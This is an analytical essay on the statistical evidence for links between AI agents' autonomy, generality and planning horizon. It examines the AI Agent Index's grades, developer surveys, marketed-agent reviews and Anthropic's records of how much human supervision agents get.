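The entry rules probably affect the correlation between autonomy and generality most by restricting the range of generality. The 30 products' autonomy grades still run from L1 to L5, so the closest worked example is the one that sets a minimum on only one trait. A moderate correlation among all deployed agents could therefore look weak in the Index.

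However, range restriction does not explain the apparent trade-off, because a minimum on each trait cannot make independent traits look negatively correlated. If selection did produce the trade-off, the more likely causes are the search prompts, the popularity test and the mix of product types. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that search volume favours consumer products over enterprise ones. Consumer chat products tend to have low autonomy grades and enterprise agents high ones, so a list with a different balance of the two could show a different correlation.

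The Index also notes that its entry rules favour well-funded companies and established products, which may limit how far the findings generalise. It relied on documentation in English and Mandarin, and it may have missed products that qualify. It suggests extending the work to domain-specific agents and agents that companies use internally, which would widen the range of generality and perhaps of autonomy.

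Statisticians can sometimes undo range restriction. If selection was on one trait, r is the correlation among the selected cases, and k is that trait's standard deviation in the full population divided by its standard deviation among the selected cases, then the correlation in the full population is

R = rk / √(1 + r²(k² − 1))

In the example with a minimum on generality alone, r is 0.41 and k is 1.66, which together give the original correlation of 0.6. A university can calculate k because it has the exam scores of the applicants it rejected. The Index has no generality scores for any product, and its published autonomy grades cover only the 30 products it included. Grading the rejected candidates on both traits would show how much the screening rules matter, but not which products the search prompts missed.

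## How far can the Index's codes and sample size be trusted?

Grading the products that the AI Agent Index left out would widen the range of scores. But it still wouldn't let anyone correlate autonomy with planning horizon, because the 2025 edition covers both in a single field.

### One field for two traits

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* calls this field "Autonomy level and planning depth". Annotators give each product one grade from L1 to L5, using a guide that describes each level in a few words. At L2, for example, the agent works independently on its own tasks, and at L3 it "takes initiative over extended time horizons". Planning depth has no separate grade, so this field alone can't show whether autonomy and planning depth are correlated.

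Of the five descriptions in the guide, only the one for L3 mentions a time horizon. Suppose an agent proposes a plan, asks the user one question about it and finishes 30 seconds later. An annotator who goes by the user's role would choose L3, because the user acted as a consultant, while one who goes by the time horizon might choose L2, because the agent did not work for long.

The annotators' comments beside the grades mention planning, but mostly to record who does it. According to the AI Agent Index's ChatGPT page, the user does the planning when a task is complex, and according to its *Browser Use* page, the agent does. Neither comment gives a number of steps, a running time or an amount of human working time. The other four fields in the same category cover approvals, monitoring, emergency stops and usage statistics, so they don't measure planning horizon either.

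The Index does not grade generality. It uses generality as an entry test, which all 30 products passed. Scores based on that test would have zero variance, so any correlation with them would be undefined.

The AI Agent Index's field for advertised use is an unreliable basis for a generality score, because developers write advertisements to sell products. The Index lists Claude Code's advertised use as "coding agent", so a score based on this field would rate it as narrow, even though it qualified for the Index only because it can do other kinds of work through code.

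### What the ranges mean

Most products have a range of grades, such as L2 to L4, so a researcher has to turn each range into a single number before calculating a correlation. That is harder than it sounds, because the ranges mean different things:

- Claude Code's L1 to L4 covers different settings, from plan mode to automatic approval.
- ChatGPT Agent's L2 to L4 covers what the user and the agent can do during one job.
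- HubSpot Breeze has L1 to L3 for an employee designing an agent, and L5 for the agent once it runs on an automatic trigger.
- Comet's L4 to L5 expresses doubt. The annotators did not know which grade was right.

Taking the midpoint would therefore be a reasonable guess for Comet, but for Breeze it would average two separate activities and describe neither. Taking the lowest or the highest grade gives quite different orders:

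| Product | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Rank by lowest | Rank by highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | L4 | L5 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2 | L4 | 2 | Joint 3 |
| Claude Code | L1 | L4 | Joint 3 | Joint 3 |
| HubSpot Breeze | L1 | L5 | Joint 3 | Joint 1 |

Breeze moves from joint last to joint first between the two orders, and their rank correlation is only 0.24. Most of the disagreement comes from the design stage, which should be left out because the question is about deployed agents. Without it, Breeze is L5 in both orders and the rank correlation rises to 0.89.

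These choices can also determine whether autonomy seems to go with generality. Suppose a researcher ranks Comet as the most general of the four, followed by ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Breeze. The rank correlation between generality and autonomy is then 0.95 with the lowest autonomy grades and zero with the highest. With the lowest grades but without Breeze's design stage, it is −0.2. Four products are far too few to show anything about agents in general, but anyone who analysed all 30 would face the same choices.

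Some ranges may also be too narrow. Staufer and colleagues put the "deep research" mode of chat products at L3 to L5. ChatGPT has such a mode but is graded L1 to L2, which seems to cover only ordinary chat. If the grade included deep research, ChatGPT's highest level would be at least L3 and possibly L5, the same as Breeze's.

### Grading the most capable version

Grading platforms by the most capable agent a customer could readily set up works for cataloguing what products make possible. It works less well for studying correlations, because a platform that can be configured in more ways has more chances of a high grade.

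Suppose each configuration of a product is equally likely to be at any level from L1 to L5. A product with one configuration would have an average grade of 3, while a product with five configurations, graded by its highest one, would average about 4.6. Platforms that support more kinds of agent are also more general, so grading by the highest configuration could make generality and autonomy look positively correlated even if general platforms were no more autonomous in typical use.

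The most autonomous configuration may not be the broadest, either. A Breeze agent can reach L5 when a change in a database triggers it, but a company might require approval for the Breeze agent that handles its widest range of requests. If we pair the L5 grade with the platform's whole range of uses, we may be describing an agent that no customer has built.

The grade may also not reflect typical use of the product, since Breeze's L5 applies only to customers who set up agents to run without the default approval step. The annotation guide asked annotators to note default options, so a researcher could use those notes to grade each product's default configuration instead.

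### L5 as a feature of the interface

The Index gives an agent L5 when the user has no way to get involved. For Browser Use, the annotators said they had "not seen affordances for any kind of user interaction" apart from assigning the task. The user can still pause or stop the agent at any time.

This is weak evidence of how well Browser Use can plan. Its developer advertises it for repetitive online tasks such as extracting data from websites and filling in forms. Claude Code can plan and carry out many steps in a programming project, but its highest grade is L4, partly because it asks for clarification when it needs to. Readers who took the field as a measure of planning depth would wrongly conclude that Browser Use plans further ahead than Claude Code.

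If Browser Use's developer added a button for taking over the browser, the agent's grade would probably fall, even if its model, tasks and plan length stayed the same. That is reasonable for a measure of autonomy, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat as a design decision. But also calling the field "planning depth" is misleading, because the grade can change when the length of the plans doesn't.

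An L5 grade can also depend on what the annotators found, since they ran no experiments. In most fields, they could write "None found" if they had no information and "None" if they had confirmed that something was absent. The L1 to L5 scale doesn't allow for this distinction, so a control they missed can raise a grade.

The AI Agent Index handles doubts about autonomy levels differently from one agent to another. It gives Comet a range but Browser Use a single level, L5, on fairly similar evidence, although for Browser Use it does record that there were no approval requirements.

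### How the team checked its work

Seven of the authors did the annotation, each responsible for certain categories of fields rather than certain products. This helps with comparisons, because if one person grades autonomy for every product and is a little too generous, all the grades rise together and their correlation with another trait hardly changes. But one person's reading of the scale can then affect every grade. If that person tends to see long-running agents as more autonomous, readers can't detect this bias from the data.

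As an exception to this division of labour, one author, Yawen Duan, led the annotations for Chinese agents. A difference in recorded autonomy between Chinese and other products could therefore be partly due to differences between annotators.

At least one other annotator then reviewed every entry. According to the AI Agent Index's methods page, this turned up discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or 2.7%, which the team settled by discussion. This low rate does not by itself show that the annotators agreed 97.3% of the time or that the autonomy grades are very reliable.

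The total of 37 discrepancies doesn't show how reliable the autonomy grades are, because only 30 of the 1,350 fields are autonomy grades. Many of the others are simple facts, such as the product's name or website address. The annotators could have disagreed about all 30 autonomy grades and had only seven discrepancies elsewhere, and the total would still be 37. The Index doesn't break the figure down by field.

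The reviewers also seem to have checked existing entries instead of grading the products afresh. A reviewer who sees "L2–L4" with a sensible explanation may accept it, even if they would have written "L3–L4" on a blank form.

Even if two people had graded blind, the raw percentage would include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

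Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. Suppose two annotators sort 30 products into "L4 or above" and "below L4", and each puts 27 products in the higher group. They would agree on 82% of the products by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 26 of the 30 (87%), kappa is only 0.26. For a scale with five ordered levels, weighted kappa gives partial credit when two grades are close. The Index reports neither kappa nor weighted kappa.

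The team also used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to look for mistakes. For each field of each product, the model searched the web for primary sources and produced its own version of the entry with a confidence rating, which a person then compared with the existing entry. This is a good way to catch a wrong price or an out-of-date standard, but it is a weaker test of the autonomy grades because the prompts included the existing annotation and asked the model to verify it.

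The team wrote to the developers on 12 December 2025 and gave them until 11 January 2026 to send corrections. Of those contacted, 23% responded in some form, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. More replies would have helped to check the grades, because developers know best when their agents ask for approval. Those who didn't reply did not necessarily agree with their grades.

Some inconsistencies remain. Staufer and colleagues call Comet's L4 to L5 the highest autonomy in the Index, although Browser Use is graded L5. They also count Gemini 2.5 Computer Use among the systems in the Index that have their own safety documentation, but it isn't among the 30 products on *The AI Agent Index* website. These are small mistakes in a large dataset, and neither changes a grade, but they suggest that a low count of discrepancies doesn't guarantee a low count of errors.

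### What unreliable grades do to a correlation

Random errors in grading make a correlation look weaker than it is. The size of the effect depends on the reliability of each set of scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between products. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

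If the true correlation between autonomy and generality is 0.6 and both scores have a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.42. If the generality score's reliability is only 0.5, the observed correlation drops to about 0.35. The 0.7 is an example, since nobody has published a reliability for the Index's grades.

Grading errors also compound the effect of range restriction. If a catalogue admits only products that are truly above average on generality, a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.41 even with perfect scores. If both scores had a reliability of 0.7 before selection, the observed correlation falls to about 0.22. The admitted products differ less from one another, but the errors are as large as before, so errors make up more of the variance. Reliability therefore falls to 0.46 for generality and 0.64 for autonomy. Multiplying 0.41 by the original 0.7 would give 0.29,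 which is too high because it ignores this drop in reliability.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, which may not be true. The annotators considered how narrow ChatGPT's tasks were when they graded its autonomy. If the same people scored generality, that impression could lower both scores. If both scores had a reliability of 0.7 and their errors correlated at 0.5, two unrelated traits would appear to correlate at 0.15. Unreliable grades can also create a weak correlation, though random error seems likely to be the bigger problem in a dataset this small.

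A second team could estimate the reliability of the codes by grading the same 30 products blind. The full annotations and the sources for each entry are available to download, so this would take little work compared with building the Index. The team could also add a separate column for planning horizon.

### Thirty products

Suppose the grades were perfect and a researcher found a correlation of 0.3 across the 30 products. To see how precise this is, statisticians usually convert the correlation r to a value z that is roughly normally distributed:

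z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.3 and n = 30, z is 0.31 and its standard error is 0.19. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to r gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.60. The data would be compatible with no correlation or a fairly strong one.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 85 products:

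n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.31)² + 3 ≈ 85

With 30 products, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 is only about 36%. A correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant at that sample size, so any significant result would overestimate a true correlation of 0.3. If grading errors and range restriction had reduced a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.22, as in the example above, detecting the weaker correlation would take more than 150 products.

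If the Index's 30 products are nearly all the ones that meet its entry rules, they aren't a sample, and a correlation of 0.3 among them has no sampling error. That is enough for a question about prominent general-purpose agents at the end of 2025. But a claim about deployed agents in general goes beyond those 30, so the correlation is again uncertain. The confidence interval may even be too narrow, because it assumes a random sample.

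It also assumes that the products are independent of one another, but many are related. The website lists five products from OpenAI, three from Google, and two each from Anthropic and Perplexity, so four of the 22 developers account for 12 of the 30 products. If one company's products resemble each other, a second product from that company adds less information than a product from another company.

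When autonomy and generality are unrelated, a rough formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ_A × ρ_G)

Here ρ_A is the correlation in autonomy between two products from the same developer, and ρ_G is the same for generality. The average group size, m, is weighted toward larger groups. We calculate it by squaring the number of products from each developer, adding the squares and dividing by 30, which gives 2. If ρ_A and ρ_G are both 0.7, the 30 products provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

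Shared base models could matter more. Almost all the products in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Suppose 24 of the 30 were divided evenly among these three families and the other six each had a model of their own. The average group size m would then be 6.6. With ρ_A and ρ_G at a lower value of 0.5, the effective sample would be about 12 or 13 products, and the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.3 would run from about −0.32 to 0.74. The real groups are harder to define, because nine of the 13 enterprise platforms let customers choose among models from different providers.

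The actual loss in effective sample size may be smaller than these examples suggest. OpenAI's ChatGPT is graded L1 to L2, while its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, belongs to a group graded L4 to L5. If sharing a developer or a model barely predicts autonomy, ρ_A is close to zero and the effective sample stays close to 30, however similar the products are in generality. Product type is probably a bigger problem, since all the browser agents have nearly the same autonomy grades.

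Correcting for unreliable grades doesn't make the sample more informative. If both scores have a reliability of 0.7, dividing an observed correlation of 0.3 by 0.7 raises it to 0.43, but it also widens the interval, which then runs from about −0.10 to 0.85.

### Scoring autonomy from code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes grading autonomy by inspecting an agent's orchestration code, which is the code used to run the agent around its underlying model. The method scores the code on two attributes of autonomy, impact and oversight. The paper demonstrates this scoring on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on some applications.

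The main advantage of code inspection is that nobody has to run the agent. Most tests of autonomy involve giving an agent tasks and watching what it does, which costs money and can be risky if the agent has real powers. Code inspection avoids much of that cost and risk, so it could cover far more than 30 agents.

It could also solve some of the problems with the Index's grades. An inspector could look for the line that makes an agent wait for approval before it runs a command, instead of inferring from a demo that no such line exists. Each configuration could have its own score, so ranges would be unnecessary. Two inspectors could also score the same code independently, which would allow a proper measure of agreement.

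Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that code inspection is cheaper and less risky, but they consider it suitable only as a preliminary evaluation because it misses how the user and the agent interact. Code can show that an agent asks for approval, but not whether the user reads each request or just clicks "yes". Their own method measures how much help an agent needs to pass a set of tasks, but the result depends partly on the agent's capability.

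Access is another obstacle because 23 of the Index's 30 products are fully closed. Outsiders could apply the method to at most seven, including Browser Use, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Staufer and colleagues used documentation and readme files even for open-source agents and did not analyse the code, so inspecting those seven would be a useful check on their grades. For the other 23, the developers would have to do the scoring or give an auditor access.

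Code inspection also wouldn't necessarily measure the traits separately. Cihon and colleagues count impact as part of autonomy, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat an agent's power to change its environment as a separate property, efficacy. A researcher testing whether autonomy and efficacy go together would have to keep the impact and oversight scores separate. Planning horizon would still need its own measure, because a 100-step limit in the code shows only how long a run can be, and the typical run might take five steps.

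## What do surveys of commercial agents show?

Another way to study the three traits is to ask developers, who know how their agents work even when outsiders can't inspect the code. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed people who build agents online between April and November 2025. The survey drew 306 valid responses, but its main results come from the 86 about deployed agents, meaning systems in full production or in a pilot.

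The survey had 47 questions, nearly all of them optional, so each result covers fewer than 86 systems:

| Question | Systems | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 69 | Technology 48%, finance and banking 44%, corporate services 42% |
| Main users | 67 | Employees 52%, outside customers 40%, other software 8% |
| Reason for using an agent | 66 | Higher productivity 80% |
| Steps before user input | 60 | Four or fewer 47%, five to ten 22% |
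| Longest acceptable response time | 53 | Minutes or longer 66% |
| Methods for checking quality | 31 | Human review 74%, an AI model as judge 52% |

The best-known result, that 68% of production agents run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, is based on 41 of 60 systems. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), for example, mentions the 306 practitioners before giving this result, which makes the sample easy to overestimate. Even if the 60 systems were a random sample of deployed agents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 80%.

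### Steps before user input

A step is a single action, such as calling the model or using a tool. Of the 60 systems, 28 can run at most four steps before they need input from the user, and 13 can run five to ten. Another 10 can run tens of steps, five can run hundreds or more, and four have no limit.

These answers mix autonomy with planning horizon, as does any count of steps before a person intervenes. The lowest group could include both an agent that stops for approval every four steps of a 40-step job and one that finishes its job in four steps.

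The wording leaves room for other differences. Respondents reported how many steps or cycles "can execute autonomously", an upper limit that may be far above the typical number. The "user" could also be another program, as it is for 8% of the systems. Pan and colleagues describe the result as the number of steps within a subtask, but the question didn't mention subtasks. A developer whose agent completes six subtasks of five steps each could reasonably have answered 5 or 30.

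An agent that takes few steps can still do work that would take a person a long time. Interviewees said that an agent that needs five minutes is more than ten times as fast as giving the task to a colleague. That implies the task would take more than 50 minutes with a colleague, though some of that may be waiting for the colleague to be free.

The survey included a better question for measuring autonomy by itself, but Pan and colleagues give no results for it. The question was whether the user acts as an operator, approver, observer or "optimizer" (someone who steps in to correct the system). These options resemble the user roles behind the L1 to L5 scale.

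The 74% figure for human review is not a substitute, because the question covered any method that gives developers confidence in the agent's output. A team whose experts test an agent before release could choose human review even if nobody watches the agent afterwards.

### Predefined workflows and one exception

In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent follows a workflow that its developers laid out in advance. People also often make the final decision. For example, one agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems only suggests actions, and an engineer decides whether to take them.

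Some teams vary the supervision from one request to the next. In seven of the case studies, an AI model judges the agent's answers while the agent is in use. The system automatically accepts answers for which the judge's confidence is high enough and sends the rest to a human expert. People also check a sample of the runs, such as 5%, even when the judge's confidence is high. The same agent therefore has more autonomy on some requests than on others, which a single autonomy score would not show.

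The typical deployed agent in this study seems to be low on all three traits, with a specialised job, short runs and a person close by. This could suggest that the traits go together, at least at the low end.

One exception is C09, which is the least constrained of the 20 agents but has one of the more specialised jobs. It moves code to new versions of the data-processing software Spark, exploring possible solutions without a predefined path. It works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't affect live systems.

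A likely reason is that its work is easy to check. Pan and colleagues note that software migration agents get quick feedback, because the new code either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. Feedback for AI agents in insurance comes much later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. If this is the reason, autonomy depends more on how easily someone can verify the work than on how general the agent is.

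### No table of scope against steps

Pan and colleagues do not include a table that counts systems by both scope and number of steps, in the paper or its appendices, so we cannot tell from their results whether narrow agents also take fewer steps. Their table of case studies groups the agents by application and has no columns for steps or supervision. The agents in it clearly differ in scope, since one optimises database queries and another assists with the whole software development process.

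Separate percentages for each trait can't replace such a table. Suppose 68% of systems take few steps and 80% of the same systems have a narrow scope. At least 48% must then have both features. But the correlation between the two could be anywhere from −0.34, if the overlap is as small as possible, to 0.73, if every system that takes few steps also has a narrow scope. Even if the two are unrelated, about 54% of systems would have both, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that they go together.

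The survey's domain data would be a poor measure of generality even if someone combined it with the step counts. Respondents listed keywords for the domains where the problem arises, so one system could get several labels. An agent that only processes invoices at a bank could count under finance, technology and corporate services, while a general research assistant might get a single label.

The labels also depend heavily on who assigns them. In an earlier version of the paper, a language model sorted the keywords, and 25% of the 69 systems were classed as technology. For the final version, three people labelled the systems, and the share rose to 48%. Their agreement averaged 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, and they disagreed mostly about systems that fitted several related domains.

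Pan and colleagues could still produce a rough cross-tabulation, because each respondent answered all the questions about a single system. With 60 systems, they would have about a 65% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, compared with 36% for the AI Agent Index's 30 products.

### Why teams limit autonomy

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability to keep their agents controllable and therefore reliable. They define reliability as consistently correct behaviour over time. Respondents most often ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge (38%, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance).

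Errors accumulate over a long run. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the result, a 10-step run succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step run only 36%. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because real agents can detect and correct some of their mistakes, but it shows why a developer might want a person to check the work after a few steps. Interviewees also mentioned the difficulty of the problem, the unpredictability of agents that make their own plans, and the need for fast responses. Step limits also reduce computing time and costs.

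*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* argues that the limits exist because models are not yet reliable enough to operate autonomously for long. The two explanations are compatible, since a developer who doesn't trust a model over 50 steps has a good reason to stop it after ten. But they have different implications for generality. If developers choose limits to suit each use, a broad agent can have tight limits and a narrow one loose limits. If the model is the main constraint, a better model might let developers relax all the limits together.

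Vendor surveys give some support to the idea of a deliberate choice. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* found that companies most often deploy agents for document processing and customer support, and that they start with constrained, repeatable workflows before expanding to more autonomous uses. Cleanlab sells software for making AI systems more reliable, so it has an interest in this account, but the account matches what the interviewees told Pan and colleagues.

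A need for reliability could make autonomy, generality and planning horizon either negatively or positively correlated. A company that will accept only so many errors may allow an agent a wide range of tasks or little supervision, but not both, which would produce a negative correlation. But companies also differ in how many errors they can tolerate and how easily they can catch them. A company with good automatic tests can relax its limits on all three traits, while a hospital may have to keep them all tight, so the traits would look positively correlated across the two.

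### Who took part

Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional networks, starting with large technology companies that do AI research, and then looked for more variety. Fifteen of the 20 cases come from late-stage or mature organisations. They publicised the survey at a summit and a meetup on AI agents, through an online course at Berkeley, and on social media. People who worked on several agents had to choose either the one they knew best or the one closest to production with the most users.

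These respondents may be more skilled or more cautious than the average developer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the bias and present their results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates".

Restricting the sample to deployed agents matters more for the correlation. Including prototypes, research projects and retired systems shifts the step counts upwards, with more systems running tens of steps or without a limit. This larger group of 89 systems contains the 60 deployed ones, so the whole shift comes from the other 29. The difference between those 29 and the deployed systems must therefore be larger than the difference between the two published distributions.

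Leaving out the long-running prototypes could therefore weaken a correlation through range restriction. Excluding them is right for a study of deployed agents, but it makes the results limited evidence of what developers can build. The teams that named their models also mostly used ones from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken.

### Newer surveys

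Nobody seems to have repeated the question about steps in 2026, but some newer surveys cover related topics. One is *The State of Agentic AI in 2026* by Nylas, a company that sells software for connecting applications to email and calendars. It found that only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval. Most teams automate low-risk actions, such as creating tickets or scheduling meetings, and keep people involved in riskier decisions.

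*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It analyses 6,003 workflows for n8n, a tool for automating business processes that is also in the AI Agent Index. In 1,592 of them (27%), a language model's output can trigger an external action without any check. In another 2,509 (42%), the output first passes through automated steps, such as validation. Only 167 (3%) have a step where a person intervenes before the action.

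Both results can be right because the Nylas figure counts teams and the n8n figures count workflows. A team that requires approval for refunds but lets agents create tickets and send reminders freely is not among Nylas' 4%, because it requires some approval. If each of those jobs were a separate n8n workflow, two of the three would run without a person. The n8n figures may understate supervision, because someone could review the results outside the workflow. Even so, they are good evidence that agents with narrow jobs aren't always closely supervised.

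Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* reports that 50% of agent projects are in production for limited uses or departments, and that 23% are in mature, company-wide use. These categories are a poor measure of generality because they mix the range of uses with the number of departments. An agent that only answers questions about holiday allowance could be in use across a whole company.

A questionnaire can also fail to distinguish what an agent can do from what people let it do. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in a software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents said their agent could take actions such as editing files or running commands. Their answers don't show whether they used those abilities or, if they did, how closely they supervised the agent.

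It is possible to record supervision and length separately. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) does this for a company that uses its own agent platform, AIOS, to work on two of its software products. For each request, it counts how often a person had to steer or correct the work, and how many cycles the work took in total:

| Product | Human interventions per request | Cycles per request |
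|---|---|---|
| Pricing execution | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Client deal negotiation | 2.6 | 9.4 |

The product with the longer jobs needed slightly fewer interventions. Two products at one company aren't enough to establish a pattern, and the cycles include work by people as well as by AIOS. But a survey that collected both numbers could test whether longer jobs get less supervision. The single question about steps before user input can't test this.

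### 102 products marketed as agents

Advertising covers far more products than developers' answers do, but it is weaker evidence. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents. They found these products in Google Cloud's list of 601 uses of AI, the AI Agents Directory, the product-launch site Product Hunt, and web searches. They included products for the general public and left out tools for developers and specialists. They stopped searching when new products only repeated uses they had already seen.

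Two of them read the marketing material, coded the advertised capabilities independently, and then agreed on a shared set of codes. They sorted the capabilities into three overlapping categories:

- Orchestration means operating other software for the user. They counted automation in 36 products and direct control of interfaces or commands in 18.
- Creation means producing things such as documents, slides and websites. Writing was the most common kind, with 25 products.
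- Insight means research, analysis and recommendations. It includes information retrieval, which 98 of the 102 products advertise.

At most 54 of the 102 products claim to operate other software, and the number is lower if any product advertises both kinds of orchestration. At least 48 products are therefore marketed as agents without making that claim. The examples under recommendations include Spotify's AI DJ and Netflix. Shome and colleagues included such products deliberately, to learn how companies use the word "agent". In a study of autonomy, though, many of these products would count as non-agents, and including them can produce a misleading correlation.

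The counts add up to 286, or 2.8 capabilities per product. This average is a poor measure of generality because it depends on how finely the researchers divided the categories and how much each company chose to advertise. The researchers also searched for products across a variety of uses, so the counts don't measure how common each use is in the market.

Autonomy is even harder to judge from advertising. A company can truthfully advertise an agent that makes presentations without mentioning how often the agent will stop and ask for a password. Companies that exaggerate may exaggerate both generality and autonomy, claiming that their product handles any task and needs no help. Scores based on these claims would then rise together because some companies exaggerate more than others.

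Shome and colleagues compared how agents are advertised with how people experience them by watching 31 people use two agents, OpenAI's Operator (since merged into ChatGPT Agent) and Manus. The participants planned a holiday, made slides or decided how to spend $2,000 on personal development. The researchers chose simple tasks that they knew the agents could do, and most participants were reasonably successful. Even so, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and when making slides it repeatedly asked users to sign in to Google Slides. One participant complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

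The agents also did better at different tasks. Participants rated usability from 0 to 100, and Operator scored higher for holiday planning (89 against 78) while Manus scored higher for slides (91 against 70). Each score came from only 10 to 13 people, and usability isn't the same as autonomy. But both companies offered a general-purpose agent, so a catalogue based on their advertising would not have shown this difference.

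## Do usage records show complex tasks being done with less supervision?

Usage records show what agents did and sometimes whether a person took part, whereas surveys and advertisements depend on what people say about their agents. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic analysed its own usage records to find out how much autonomy people give agents and how risky the agents' actions are.

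Anthropic used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude into their own software, and a second set of records from Claude Code sessions. For the API sample, Claude read each tool call together with the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. It estimated how complex the goal was and whether a person was involved, and scored autonomy and risk from 1 to 10.

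A person had some involvement in 87% of the calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run). Agents therefore seem to get more autonomy when the goal is more complex, but the relation is modest. In a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of call, these percentages would give a correlation of about 0.24 between complexity and the absence of a person.

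### Why people might supervise complex tasks less

Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Later research at the company gives this some support. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

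If this is the reason, supervision depends on the number of steps, not on complexity. Sorting ten thousand invoices is simple, but nobody would want to approve each one. A person could easily check a difficult job that takes three steps. Complex tasks would then get less supervision only because they tend to be long.

Anthropic also suggests that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Anthropic can't check this explanation for API users because it can't see how long they have been using Claude.

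Experience alone probably doesn't account for the whole difference. If API users behaved like Claude Code users, and experienced people brought 60% of the complex tasks but only 20% of the simple ones, Claude would work without approval on 32% of the complex tasks and 24% of the simple ones. That gap is 8 points, compared with 20 in the API records.

Users can approve fewer actions in advance without supervising less. New users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action in advance. They may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

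Two other analyses of Claude's users have differing results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. The gap appeared in every kind of work and at every level of estimated task value, so it isn't only because experts choose bigger jobs. "Expert" here means someone who knows the task's subject well, not necessarily someone who has used Claude Code for a long time.

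In the March 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared newer users of Claude.ai, its chat application, with people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier. The longer-standing users were less likely to hand over a whole task with little back-and-forth and more likely to work through it with Claude. The link between users' experience and the independence they give AI may therefore hold for coding agents but not for chat.

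### More questions on harder tasks

In Claude Code, too, complex tasks seem to get more human attention. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but that increase was smaller.

Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to get approval or confirmation before acting (11%). A user who answers such questions is directing the work, even if they have switched off approval for individual actions.

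This is compatible with the API result, because a complex task can involve more questions and still have a smaller share of supervised actions. For example, if a simple task takes four actions and one question, and a complex task takes 40 actions and two questions, the complex task has twice as many questions but only one for every 20 actions. Whether it counts as more or less supervised than the simple task depends on which measure a researcher uses.

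The amount of supervision also depends on which decisions people keep. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A user can therefore let Claude take dozens of actions without stepping in and still have decided what the work should achieve.

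Claude's runs were longer when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the decisions about carrying out the work, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. If planning horizon is measured in steps, this is some of the best evidence that it rises with autonomy across sessions. But actions per prompt is also partly a measure of autonomy, as is the number of steps company agents take before a person intervenes.

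### Simple jobs that run unattended

Anthropic also grouped similar tool calls into clusters and averaged their scores. Some of the clusters with the highest autonomy are simple, narrow jobs:

| Cluster of tool calls | Autonomy (1–10) | Risk (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that systems are running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
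| Monitoring email for urgent business messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

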